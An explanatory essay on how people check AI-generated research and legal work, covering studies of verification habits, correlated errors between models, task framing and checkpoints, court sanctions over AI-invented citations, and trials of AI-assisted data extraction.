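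The analyst learns more from a short independent search. Suppose the tool found 30 relevant news reports about the rival, and she found 20 in an hour of her own searching, including 16 that the tool had also found. The tool therefore found 80% of her reports. If it found the same share of all the relevant reports, there are about 37 or 38 in total (30 ÷ 0.8). The two searches together found 34, which leaves three or four that neither found. This assumes that the searches miss reports independently. In practice both will tend to find the stories that many outlets covered, so the number still missing is probably higher. Even so, the analyst has found four reports that the tool missed, without repeating the whole search. The New York City Bar Association already advises lawyers to supplement AI research with human research, which Williams calls a redundancy rule.

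Williams accepts that lawyers can measure omissions in the document review that precedes a trial, where software picks out relevant documents from a fixed collection. People can label a sample by hand and estimate recall, the share of relevant documents that the software found. Courts have accepted such estimates for over a decade. Williams argues that the method does not carry over to generated text, because a brief or memo is a single piece of writing and not a selection from a fixed set.

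That is true of the briefing as a whole, since nobody can list every fact that might matter to an acquisition. But parts of it are selections from a fixed set. If the rival made 60 stock exchange announcements in 2024, there is a complete list of those that mention packaging, and the desk can measure what the tool missed. When checking is expensive, one option Williams lists for lawyers is to break up the task and use the tool only on the parts where its reliability is known and its output can be checked. The argument still applies fully to open questions, such as what could go wrong with the purchase, where extra searching makes an omission less likely but can't rule one out.

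### How people check in practice

People's reports of their own checking are not very reliable. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a winter 2024–25 survey of 192 people, most of them in Germany or Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Of those who used such tools, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% selectively and 11% never. But some who claimed to verify everything also admitted relying uncritically on AI summaries. The survey included an example of a hallucination, which may have encouraged people to present themselves as careful.

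Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. This result is compatible with the much lower figure of 11%, because people who check selectively also leave some answers unchecked. The selective and never groups in the smaller survey add up to 62%.

Watching people work avoids some of the problems of asking them about it. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 academic researchers, mostly doctoral students, over video calls. Each spent 30 minutes thinking aloud while doing a research task they had already planned to do with an AI tool, followed by an interview. They did not know beforehand that the study was about verification.

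Six of the 16 participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own work. Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that this moment may never come. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without checking further. One saw that the tool had named the wrong version of an AI model but decided the error did not matter for her purpose, and not checking further may well have been a reasonable use of her time. Another participant checked one quotation in a summary, found its two halves in separate sentences of the paper, and did not check the next two quotations.

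Participants who knew a topic well noticed small discrepancies and went to the source. Those new to it often did not verify the answer at all, even though newcomers are the least able to spot an error by reading.

When people did check, their methods sometimes failed. Several searched a paper for a phrase from the AI's answer, which does not work if the tool has reworded the idea. One asked the same tool three times for sources and got invented references and the same two links. Another discarded a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. The false label, an error of commission, could lead to an error of omission in the researcher's own work.

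The participants also struggled to validate the AI tools' answers. The tools often opened by paraphrasing the request and then listed papers with fitting titles, but some of the papers did not support the point. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this an "illusion of relevance". Some participants assumed they had made a mistake and reread their prompts before they realised that the answer had drifted from the question.

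The study is small, and its method misses quick decisions not to check, because people rarely say those aloud. Its participants were at least trained researchers. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied people with no such training who used AI for their own legal problems. They collected 153 accounts posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026. Only 17.3% of the accounts mentioned any independent check, such as consulting a lawyer, an official source or another AI model. Separately, in 19.6% of the discussions the writer asked other Reddit users to assess the advice while there was still time to act on their replies.

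Owens and colleagues treat the 17.3% as a lower bound, because people may check something without mentioning it in a post. People who post about their cases may also differ from those who don't. The figure therefore doesn't measure what share of users check, and it is weak evidence about law librarians. It does suggest that most of the people who posted didn't think checking was worth mentioning.

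### Whether a second AI tool counts as independent evidence

In 9.8% of the Reddit accounts, the writer compared answers from several AI models. This counts as an independent check in the study, so it makes up more than half of the checking that people reported. One of the academics observed by Visani Scozzi and colleagues did the same, and was reassured when Gemini gave an answer that ChatGPT had also given.

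A second tool's agreement is stronger evidence when the tool repeats fewer of the first tool's mistakes. In the briefing, each statement has 19 to 1 odds of being right. Suppose a second tool agrees with 95% of the correct statements. If it also agrees with 10% of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the odds to about 180 to 1 (19 × 0.95 ÷ 0.10). If it agrees with 60% of the wrong ones, the odds rise only to about 30 to 1, and the chance of error falls from 5% to just over 3%.

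Tests suggest that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time when both were wrong. The models in the test agreed substantially more often, and two closely related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

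Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied how well a model's consistency predicts correctness when it answers the same question 50 times. On difficult science and mathematics questions, the link was positive but weak, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the science results, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. In a smaller, exploratory comparison, GPT and Claude models, at least the smaller ones, chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

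GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, so the 48% doesn't reflect current error rates. Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate the overlap, because they offer only a few wrong answers. But errors in free-form answers can overlap too. In McLaren and Rowe's test, four of the eight tools invented much the same dispute.

When two AI tools agree on a statement, the second adds little support if it answers from its training or finds the same web page as the first. A tool that opens a company's annual report and quotes the line with its revenue figure is more useful, because an analyst can check the line herself. The evidence then comes from the report, and the tool has only saved her time finding it.

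Disagreement between two tools is more informative than agreement. If they give different growth rates, at least one is wrong, and the analyst knows which statement to look up first. A second tool can also help with omissions. If it lists a lawsuit that the first left out, she can search the court's records for the case rather than trust either tool. But tools with shared weaknesses may both miss the same lawsuit, so its absence from both answers is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

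## Human input at the start of a task

The checks described so far all begin after an AI tool has written something. Many people who work with AI argue that human effort matters at least as much earlier, when someone is deciding what to ask for. They think people should set the task and review the result, and leave the steps in between to AI.

### The AI sandwich and Narayanan's three layers

The popular version of this claim is the "AI sandwich", which Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *AI Sandwich* (2026) defines as a workflow in which people frame a task, an AI system does the analysis or produces the output, and people then review, interpret and apply the result. In Every's *The AI Sandwich*, a podcast transcript, Kieran Klaassen says he came to the idea while building software with AI agents. Once he and the model had worked out what the problem was, the model could write a good plan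 and carry it out without him. He came back at the end to click through the product and notice what felt wrong. Klaassen also thinks people should stay out of the middle, though not everyone who uses the phrase would agree. His evidence is his own experience with software, and he doesn't compare it with other ways of working.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, divides knowledge work into three layers called decide, execute and deliver. He presented the model in a July 2026 keynote in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). In software, deciding means understanding what customers require, writing the specification and planning. Executing means coding and debugging. Delivering includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to be accountable for it. At a research desk, deciding means settling the client's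 question, executing means searching and drafting, and delivering means checking the briefing and taking responsibility for it.

Narayanan estimates that execution was only about a third of the work even before AI. If so, a team whose AI tools executed everything instantly would still have two-thirds of its work left and could finish at most 50% more projects. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor for AI as Normal Technology, cites a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. In that study, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. This fits the estimate, although AI-written code may also be longer.

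*AI and the 'skinny hamburger, fat bun' problem* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Narayanan expects the outer layers to survive and grow. He reasons that when execution takes less effort, projects are easier to start, but it is harder to keep up with deciding on them and verifying them. A desk that used to write two briefings a week and can now generate twenty has twenty questions to settle and twenty drafts to check. The essay adds that once AI can make a particular kind of decision, making it well no longer gives a firm an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions.

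These arguments are about where people will spend their time. A desk could spend most of its week on framing and checking without its briefings becoming more accurate, so the model does not show that early input makes the result more reliable. The essay also describes the layers as conceptual and says that people often switch between them during a project, which the image of a sandwich tends to hide.

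### What framing involves

Framing is the work people do before the AI starts, when they settle the question, the sources, the tool and the standard the answer must meet. Librarians begin with a reference interview, a conversation to find out what someone needs, which may differ from what they asked for. For example, when the strategy director asks for "a briefing on the rival", the librarian asks what she will use it for and what she already knows, and learns that she wants the packaging division and plans to sell the rest. The draft can then leave out the statement about the group's 6,200 employees, which is accurate but nearly useless to her. The interview also prevents some errors of omission, because the librarian now knows to ask which customers the packaging division depends on.

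Jinfo's *From researchers to strategic advisors* (2026), based on interviews with Jinfo subscribers, reports that information professionals increasingly see their value in framing questions and interpreting context, and less in finding information. It treats good prompting as a new use of the old skill of asking a good research question.

The librarian should also remove false premises from the question. Suppose the director's request mentions "the market report that ranked the rival first in packaging", and no such report exists. An AI tool may supply whatever the question presupposes, as most of the tools in McLaren and Rowe's test did. The briefing's nonexistent market report could have arisen this way. If the librarian checks for the report before using the tool and finds that it doesn't exist, she can prevent a fabrication by dropping it from the request. If she can't tell whether it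 exists, she can ask the tool an open question, such as which published rankings include the rival.

The choice of sources is tied to the choice of tool, since some tools search the open web and others use only the documents they are given. If the desk limits the tool to the rival's filings and a licensed news archive, and the software rejects any citation that doesn't match a document in that collection, a nonexistent report can't appear as a source. Telling the tool to "use reliable sources" doesn't guarantee this. But a closed collection makes omissions more likely, because news that a large customer is leaving might appear only in a trade magazine outside it.

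Contracts and privacy rules narrow the choice further. Frechette, who co-founded an AI research tool, and Pierce-Lopez, a college librarian, point out that many publishers prohibit people from uploading their content to AI tools. In medical institutions, privacy law often determines whether staff can use a tool at all. A company planning an acquisition also has reason to keep its questions out of a public chatbot.

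Inclusion rules set out in advance what counts. For the briefing, they might define growth as growth in packaging revenue without acquisitions, and require every figure to come from the latest annual report that gives it. A tool that followed these rules would use the restated 2024 revenue and subtract the revenue of the business that the rival bought that January. This would prevent both the outdated figure and the false conclusion that demand was strong. A date limit, such as January 2021 to the end of last month, keeps out old material and lets the director see which events the briefing can't cover.

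The desk also has to decide which tasks AI should not do. Frechette and Pierce-Lopez would leave people in charge of choosing and combining sources, managing ethical and legal risk, and connecting research to local needs. In Information Today's *AI and the Library* (2025), which mostly quotes company executives, Edward Tian of GPTZero would give AI the "highest volume/lowest judgment-type tasks". These are sensible rules of thumb, but a research desk might do better to ask whether anyone could catch the AI's mistakes. For example, nobody can measure how many risks of the purchase a tool missed, so listing the risks is a good job for someone who knows the industry.

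Denise Agosto, a professor at Rutgers University, objects in the same article to dividing tasks into human ones and AI ones, and prefers to think about people using AI to solve problems. For example, the analyst could list the risks herself before asking a tool for any she had missed, since seeing the tool's list first might shape her own. Narayanan's personal rule is to master a task before using AI for it, because otherwise he would lose what little skill he had.

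### Whether early input is worth more than late correction

Some people argue that an hour of human input at the start of a task is worth more than an hour of review at the end. They reason that an early mistake affects all the work that follows, that fixing it late takes more work, and that a reviewer may miss it anyway. The argument assumes that people know what they want at the start.

Early mistakes can spread. If the desk researches the whole group instead of the packaging division, most of the forty statements may be useless. But the first request may influence the research less than this example suggests. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) describes agents that worked on the same question with different information about the user. In 363 of 390 comparisons, the agents visited the same broad subproblem with either set of information. The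 measured contrast between users was 0.15 in the agents' search requests and 0.83 in their final recommendations. Some of the information about the user might therefore have been just as useful if the agent had received it later, after gathering its material and just before writing its advice.

In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to directly comparing early and late input. They shortened 100 research requests, each paired with an existing report, to leave out some of what the user wanted. Seven models researched every shortened request twice, once alone and once with the chance to ask questions while planning, researching and writing. Another language model, which had access to the existing report, played the user. Asking questions raised the average score for closeness to the existing report by 6.4 points out of 100, though 19.9% of the reports scored lower than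 the versions written without questions.

For two of the models, Feng and colleagues also tested questions at one stage only, using 30 of the requests.

| When the model could ask questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| While planning | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| While researching | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| While writing | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| At all three stages | 78.4 | 63.2 |

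Asking questions at the planning stage helped both models more than asking at any other single stage, even though planning allowed one round of questions and research allowed three. For Llama, questions at the planning stage produced about nine-tenths of the gain from asking throughout. For Gemini, the stronger model, they produced less than half, and planning beat research by only half a point, which could easily be chance. Models that scored lower without asking questions generally gained more from asking them, so today's better models may gain less. The score measures how well a report matches a target, not whether the report is true.

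Other studies of research agents also indicate that early clarification helps, but they have similar limits. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) reports that refining the question first made the output suit the user better, with little loss of quality. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found that better clarifying questions correlated with better final reports, but a more capable system would probably produce both.

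Whether late repairs are difficult depends on who makes them. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), five research agents revised their own reports in response to simulated feedback. They made over 90% of the requested changes but damaged 16% to 28% of the content that their first drafts had covered. When the feedback asked OpenAI's deep research tool to fix one gap or weakness, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 10 to 17 percentage points. Sending a briefing back to the tool is therefore risky, whereas an analyst who corrects one growth rate by hand leaves the rest of the briefing intact. Late repair is hard when the scope of the research is wrong, but easy when a single figure is wrong, provided that someone notices it.

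People often miss errors in AI answers. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each saw one answer that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its source. Six identified the broken requirement and only one identified the factual error. This gives some support for preventing errors early, but framing the task works best against answers that don't meet the client's requirements, and people found those errors more easily in this small pilot.

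The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people know what they want at the start. The director may not realise that she cares about the packaging division's customers until she reads a draft that mentions them. A reference interview reduces this problem, but some needs become clear only once people have findings to react to.

### How clarifying questions affect the later check

Early input can also make people less careful at the end. In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked 180 people to judge AI answers to everyday problems, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half got the answers straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences for each problem. Everyone saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by recommending a lock that would arrive after the installation deadline.

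The participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also accepted more of the correct answers (76% against 61%). The questions seem to have made them more likely to accept answers in general, but no better at telling good answers from bad.

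Participants accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part of the problem that the tool had asked about, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled. Someone who has told the tool that she wants to install the lock herself may assume that it has dealt with the deadline too. Another possible explanation is that people look less closely at an answer that reflects their own choices.

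Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of faults for both groups, whereas in practice good clarifying questions should lead to fewer. Their figures can be used to estimate how many fewer there would have to be to keep the number of accepted errors the same. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are wrong and reviewers accept 39% of the wrong ones, or about eight. If reviewers accept 52%, they will also accept about eight when 15 answers are wrong. If professionals behaved like these participants, clarifying questions would therefore have to prevent a quarter of the errors to make up for the less careful review. A desk might reduce this problem by having a colleague who took no part in the framing check the answers, though the experiment did not test that.

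None of these experiments isolates the effect of framing in a professional information service, and none compared errors in finished briefings prepared with and without a reference interview. Feng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues mostly used simulated users, while Zheng and colleagues tested members of the public on shopping, travel and similar decisions. The experiments do provide reasonable evidence that a research tool with more information about what a client wants usually produces a report closer to it.

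### Tools that ask their own questions

Research tools can now ask clarifying questions and write their own plans, so the desk may not need a person to frame the task. Klaassen himself says the front end of the sandwich may eventually be fully automated. Dan Shipper, who interviewed him for Every, replies that people are good at changing the frame of a problem. His example is someone with a sore knee, who can take a painkiller but might do better to stretch or to stop running on hard surfaces. The example is not very convincing, because a chatbot could easily suggest all three.

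A better reply is that the tool lacks information. The director's plan to sell everything except packaging may not be written down anywhere the tool can search. A tool that asks her about it takes over part of the reference interview, and may do it well, but the answer still has to come from her or from someone who knows her plans. Each question also takes some of her time. A librarian who has worked with her for years could answer many of them for her, and could tell the tool things it didn't ask about.

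A more serious objection is that good framing does not stop a model from making things up. No reference interview would have prevented the briefing's wrong growth rate, for example. Suppose framing removes the nonexistent market report but leaves the wrong growth rate, cutting the average from two errors per briefing to one. Under the same simple assumption that errors are independent, the chance of an error-free briefing rises from 13% to about 36% (0.975⁴⁰). That is a large improvement, but nearly two-thirds of briefings would still contain an error.

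### Checkpoints during the task

Klaassen's advice not to intervene partway through is riskier for long tasks, because a tool that misunderstands something in the first minute may go on searching for an hour. *InterDeepResearch* (2026) reports that most deep research systems let users submit a query and receive a report, with little interaction in between. One user wanted to tell the agent to explore more broadly when it got stuck in details. A checkpoint is a planned pause at which a person can approve or change the work before the tool continues. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes a research agent that writes its plan as a live document, which the user can edit after pausing the run.

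At a checkpoint before the search, the tool lists the questions it will research, and the analyst might see that none concerns the packaging division's customers. At a second checkpoint, after the search and before the writing, she reviews the source list. She can remove a market report she can't find, replace the 2024 annual report with the 2025 one where the later report restates a figure, and add the trade magazine the tool missed. Reviewing 25 sources this way takes much less time than checking 40 statements.

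*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested checkpoints on the plan and on individual steps. In the study, 248 participants used an agent based on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, for six everyday tasks such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. Some participants could edit the plan, some could oversee each step, some could do both and the rest could do neither. Editing improved the worst plan, which combined two actions in one step, but made all three perfect plans worse, by 0.2 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Overseeing the steps clearly helped in only one task, where the agent tended to choose the wrong itinerary. Among people who could not edit the plan, it raised the success rate on that task from 6% to 23%.

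Across all six tasks, people with both kinds of control succeeded 56% of the time and people with neither succeeded 54%, which is not a meaningful difference. Many participants also trusted flawed plans. Checkpoints on the plan therefore seem to help when the plan is bad and the person can tell. An analyst who knows the subject would probably edit better than these participants did, but she should still change a plan only if she can say what is wrong with it. As agents get better at planning, a larger share of people's edits will be unnecessary.

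*PaperClaw* (2026), which describes a system that writes scientific papers, also suggests that intervention mainly helps runs that would otherwise go badly. A paper written with human feedback and another written without it both scored 7.0, while an unguided run that stalled before producing any results scored 3.0. This is only an illustration, because the papers were very few and on different topics. Feng and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-5.1 and Gemini, where questions mainly raised the scores of the weakest reports.

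There is less evidence about checkpoints on the source list, which neither He and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested separately. The *DRNOISE* experiment, in which one false document often misled an agent that could otherwise solve the task, gives good reason to expect them to help. But Hirsch and colleagues traced most of the errors in one system's final reports to the stage that assembled the notes after the search. An analyst who approved the source list for the briefing would remove the nonexistent market report but keep the annual report, which is a good source, and the tool could still get the growth rate wrong.

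## Human review at the end of a task

Final review is the human check of the AI's finished output before it goes to a client, court or reader. It is the last chance to catch an error such as the briefing's wrong growth rate. Organisations also use it to make a named person answerable for what they release.

A firm can make someone answerable for a briefing without catching its errors, though people tend to assume the two go together because someone who will take the blame has a reason to look carefully. Suppose the head of the research desk skims the briefing in five minutes, notices nothing odd and signs the cover note. The strategy director now knows whom to call if the acquisition goes badly, but both errors are still in the briefing. Conversely, a junior analyst who checks the growth rate against the annual report and corrects it catches an error, though nobody will hold her responsible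 for the briefing.

Williams describes the certification of court filings in similar terms. A lawyer who certifies a filing accepts personal responsibility for it, whatever the AI tool produced, rather than asserting that she was right to rely on the tool.

### What the duties require

Lawyers have the most explicit duties. In 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies its model rules of conduct to generative AI. According to Williams, the opinion advises lawyers to reasonably understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to verify its output. The right amount of verification depends on "the GAI tool and the specific task that it performs". A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results", and she may draw on other people's expertise.

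If the research desk followed the same principle, it would check some parts of the briefing more closely than others. Revenue figures copied from an annual report might need only a light check if the desk has already tested the tool on annual reports. The tool's conclusion that demand is strong would need a much closer check, because the earlier testing did not cover such judgements.

New York's state court system adopted 22 NYCRR Part 161 in March 2026, which took effect on June 1. It permits AI use and offers a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge has done so, anyone who uses AI for a filing must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations and "carefully review" the document. They must also "independently ensure" that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". A signature attests that the review took place, and a judge may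 impose sanctions if it did not. People who represent themselves have the same duties as lawyers.

To comply with the ban on fabricated material, the reviewer must make sure that none remains. The duty of careful review covers everything else, including real cases that do not support the argument, but the quoted wording does not specify how much care is enough. A lawyer could therefore have a clear rule for invented cases, which are easy to find, but little guidance on the errors that take longest to find.

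Some courts require more than a signature on filings drafted with AI. One order listed by Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI, requires a certification that names the AI tool, identifies the portions of the filing drafted with it, and confirms that all the AI-generated material is accurate. Certifying accuracy is a stricter promise than certifying that a review took place, because a lawyer can review a document carefully and still miss an error.

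Systematic reviewers had strict rules on checking before they began using AI. As *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) explains, Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently. Teams with less time or money may have one person extract the data and another verify it. A joint position statement on AI from Cochrane and three other research bodies makes researchers responsible for their final output.

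Under the European Union's AI Act, human review can remove the need to label AI-generated text. Article 50(4) applies to organisations that use AI to generate text and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that AI generated the text, unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. The duty could cover a law library's public bulletin on changes to tenancy law, but not a confidential briefing for one director. The exception sets no standard for how many errors the review must catch.

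### A verification policy that a partner ignored

A June 2026 sanctions order, *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, shows that a written duty achieves little when nobody carries it out. In this dispute over legal fees in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, lawyers on both sides had cited cases that did not exist, four in the city's briefs and two in the plaintiff's. The court discovered this when it tried to look the cases up.

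The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm that had been using an AI research tool for only 90 days. She did not verify any of the tool's output, although her firm required its lawyers to do so independently and most of the professional courses she attended in 2025 had covered AI. She told the judge, Sharion Aycock, that the tool's designer had built it for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock expressed concern about this, the lawyer said the tool was supposed to cover the region.

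Aycock found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and called her disregard of the firm's policy "particularly egregious". Aycock fined her $3,500 and barred her from appearing in the district for two years.

The plaintiff's lead drafter worked alone and had no AI policy. She said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. She received the same two-year bar, a $2,500 fine and an order to take a course on AI. In March 2026, two months after apologising to Aycock at a hearing, she had filed two documents containing nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

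A lawyer with a policy and training therefore made the same mistake as a lawyer with neither. This shows that a policy can fail, but not how often. If a policy prompted another lawyer to check her citations and delete an invented case, no judge would hear about it.

The city's lawyer argued that she had not misrepresented the law, because her legal propositions were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting an Alabama judge who had called the same outcome "a stroke of pure luck" and warned that leniency would tempt lawyers who are already confident of their conclusions to skip the check. Under Rule 11, the federal rule on signatures, a court asks whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable when she signed, so a lawyer can break the rule even if the brief's legal arguments are sound.

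Holding the lawyers accountable also hurt their clients. Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case, which left both sides without representation, and gave the clients 60 days to find new counsel. She had already cancelled the trial set for March.

### Local counsel who sign

US federal courts often require an out-of-state lawyer to work with a local one, who also signs the filings and is supposed to serve as a second reviewer. In one case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, neither local lawyer had checked any citations. The plaintiff's local counsel had discussed the substance of the drafts with her colleague. The city's local counsel had let his colleague add his signature to earlier documents that he had not read, and he did not know that she was filing these ones. Judge Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp" and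 fined each local lawyer $1,000.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers had broken rules of professional conduct with a 2025 brief that cited authorities AI had invented. The judge fined two of them $3,000 each but did not fine the third, the local counsel, who took responsibility for the errors even though he said he had received the filing at the last minute.

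The local lawyer's candour or his lack of time may have persuaded the judge, and punishing the people who used the tool does seem fairer. But if courts regularly excused late review, lawyers would have less reason to demand drafts early. The brief would still carry the local lawyer's signature, which others might take as a sign that he had checked it.

In the patent case *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), local counsel also received his drafts on the day they were due. He told the US District Court for the District of Kansas that he read both documents in full and generally understood their arguments. None of the quotations or citations caught his attention, so he did not check any of them and relied on the colleagues who had drafted the documents. Those colleagues had not asked for more time and apparently had not discussed doing so.

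One brief cited a nonexistent case twice and attributed invented quotations to several real ones. It misquoted one court as saying that expert evidence should not be excluded simply because the expert had misread a patent's terms. In the real decision, the court had approved excluding evidence that relied on such a misreading. A reader of the brief had no reason to suspect the contradiction but could have found it by opening the decision. A Kansas judge sanctioned four of the five lawyers, including the local counsel.

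### What makes a review nominal

The Kansas lawyer did review the documents in the ordinary sense, and he probably would have noticed a missing paragraph or an argument that made no sense. But he did not compare the quotations with the cases, the one check that would have revealed that they were invented. A review is nominal when the reviewer can complete it and sign without a realistic chance of finding the errors that matter.

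Lack of time is the most obvious cause. If the colleague who reviews the 40-statement briefing has 20 minutes, she has 30 seconds for each statement, which is barely enough to open an annual report and find the right page. She can read the whole briefing or properly check a few statements. Her manager could move the deadline, but only if someone asks before the briefing is due. She also needs permission to hold the briefing back, because otherwise she has to approve it by five o'clock whatever she finds.

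A reviewer who has all afternoon to check a briefing still needs access to its sources. The briefing might cite a market report behind a subscription that only two people on the desk have. If she can't open the report, she can't tell whether it is real or the AI invented it. She might accept the citation because the title sounds right, or because she assumes that a colleague with a subscription has seen the report.

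Requests for review are often vague. "Please look this over before it goes out" might mean correcting the grammar, judging the argument or checking forty citations, and a reviewer with little time will usually choose the quickest. In the Mississippi case, the plaintiff's local counsel and her colleague discussed the substance of the drafts, but neither took responsibility for looking up the cases. It would be better to ask the reviewer to open the source for every figure, confirm the number and the year, and mark each statement they can't confirm.

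A judge's questions in another case can help make the task specific. When Will ordered the Delaware lawyer who had removed only the quotation marks to explain himself, she asked what instructions the paralegals had received, which tools they had used to verify the citations, whether any attorney had checked the cited text, and whether the paralegals' corrections had reached the final brief. A research desk could settle these points before it starts a review. The last one is easy to overlook, but a careful reviewer's work is wasted if someone sends the director the earlier draft.

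Will's order also required the lawyer's firm to show why it should not share responsibility, since the court's rules make a firm jointly responsible unless the circumstances are exceptional. That is a good principle for research desks too. If a manager gives a reviewer 20 minutes and no subscription, the output is reviewed in name only, and it would be unfair to blame only the person who signed.

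### A review that researchers measured

Systematic reviewers have tested final human review on data extraction, a task in which each item is clearly defined. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting data from medical studies. In one, a version of Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person then verified it, while in the other, people did all the work.

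The comparison ran alongside six ongoing systematic reviews of medical and other interventions and covered 63 studies and 9,341 data items. Judges who did not know which method had produced each extraction compared the results and classified the errors. The reference standard was a more thorough human extraction, according to *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, an earlier version of the paper.

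| Measure | AI extraction, human verification | Human-only extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (items handled correctly) | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity (reported items correctly captured) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value (extracted items that were correct) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with any error | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The method that used AI also took less time, by a median of 41 minutes per study.

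For an average study, these percentages amount to about 13 incorrect items with AI and 16 without it, including about four major errors in each case. The difference in major errors is too small to show that one method was safer, since the 95% confidence intervals were 2.2% to 2.8% with AI and 2.4% to 3.1% without. Those intervals may also be too narrow, because their width is about right for 9,341 independent items, but a confusing table in one study could cause several errors at once.

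Almost everything that either method recorded was right. Missed items were the most common error in both, even though an extraction form lists what the reviewer should look for. A briefing has no such form, so omissions are probably harder to notice.

Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that judging agreement and classifying errors involved subjective decisions. The two methods disagreed on 22.8% of items, but their error rates add up to only 20%. Even if the methods never erred on the same item, the judges must have accepted both versions of at least 2.8% of items, which gives some idea of how much subjectivity was involved. Recording how long people spent was also difficult, so the 41-minute figure is approximate.

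The results show that a process ending in human verification can match one done entirely by people, but not how much the verification contributed, because the comparison had no group in which the AI's extractions went unchecked. If Claude alone was wrong on 25% of items, the reviewers caught most of its errors, but if it was wrong on 10%, they caught very few. The earlier version of the paper concluded that using a language model "can improve accuracy". The published version says only that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative, which fits the evidence better.

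The three models in the trial, Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are all old. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, the paper that sets out Cochrane's extraction rules, describes a newer comparison that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. It is a protocol posted in June 2026, so it contains no results. In one team, a person will extract the data and another person will verify it. In the other, the model will extract the data and a person will verify it against the same documents.

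The planned study will use 100 randomised trials of children's health in Canada, whereas the earlier study used the mixture of studies that six working review teams needed. The form has 70 items per trial, and the researchers will count 44 of them as independent, giving 4,400 in total. They will write and revise their prompts on ten practice trials, then leave the prompts unchanged. They will also repeat some extractions after a week and a month to see whether the model gives the same answers, and test whether it can find and correct its own errors.

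The plan will probably make both methods look more accurate than they are, because a senior researcher will check an item against the original trial only if the two teams disagree about it. If the model misreads a table, its human reviewer accepts the mistake, and someone on the other team makes the same mistake, the item will count as correct. The study should still be a fair guide to which method makes more errors that the other does not.

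The reviewers in both studies have a far better chance of catching errors than the local counsel in the court cases did, because they have a defined list of items to verify and, in the planned study, will also have the original documents. The 2025 trial is therefore good evidence for having a person verify extracted data, but much weaker evidence for having a partner read a memo before it goes out.

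### Whether procedure has replaced evidence

Williams argues that legal institutions rely on procedure because they lack evidence. Opinion 512 advises lawyers to adjust their checking to the tool and the task. To do that, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at that task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Existing studies measure how often particular tools failed at one point in time, but not how serious the errors were or how many of them reviewers catch. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

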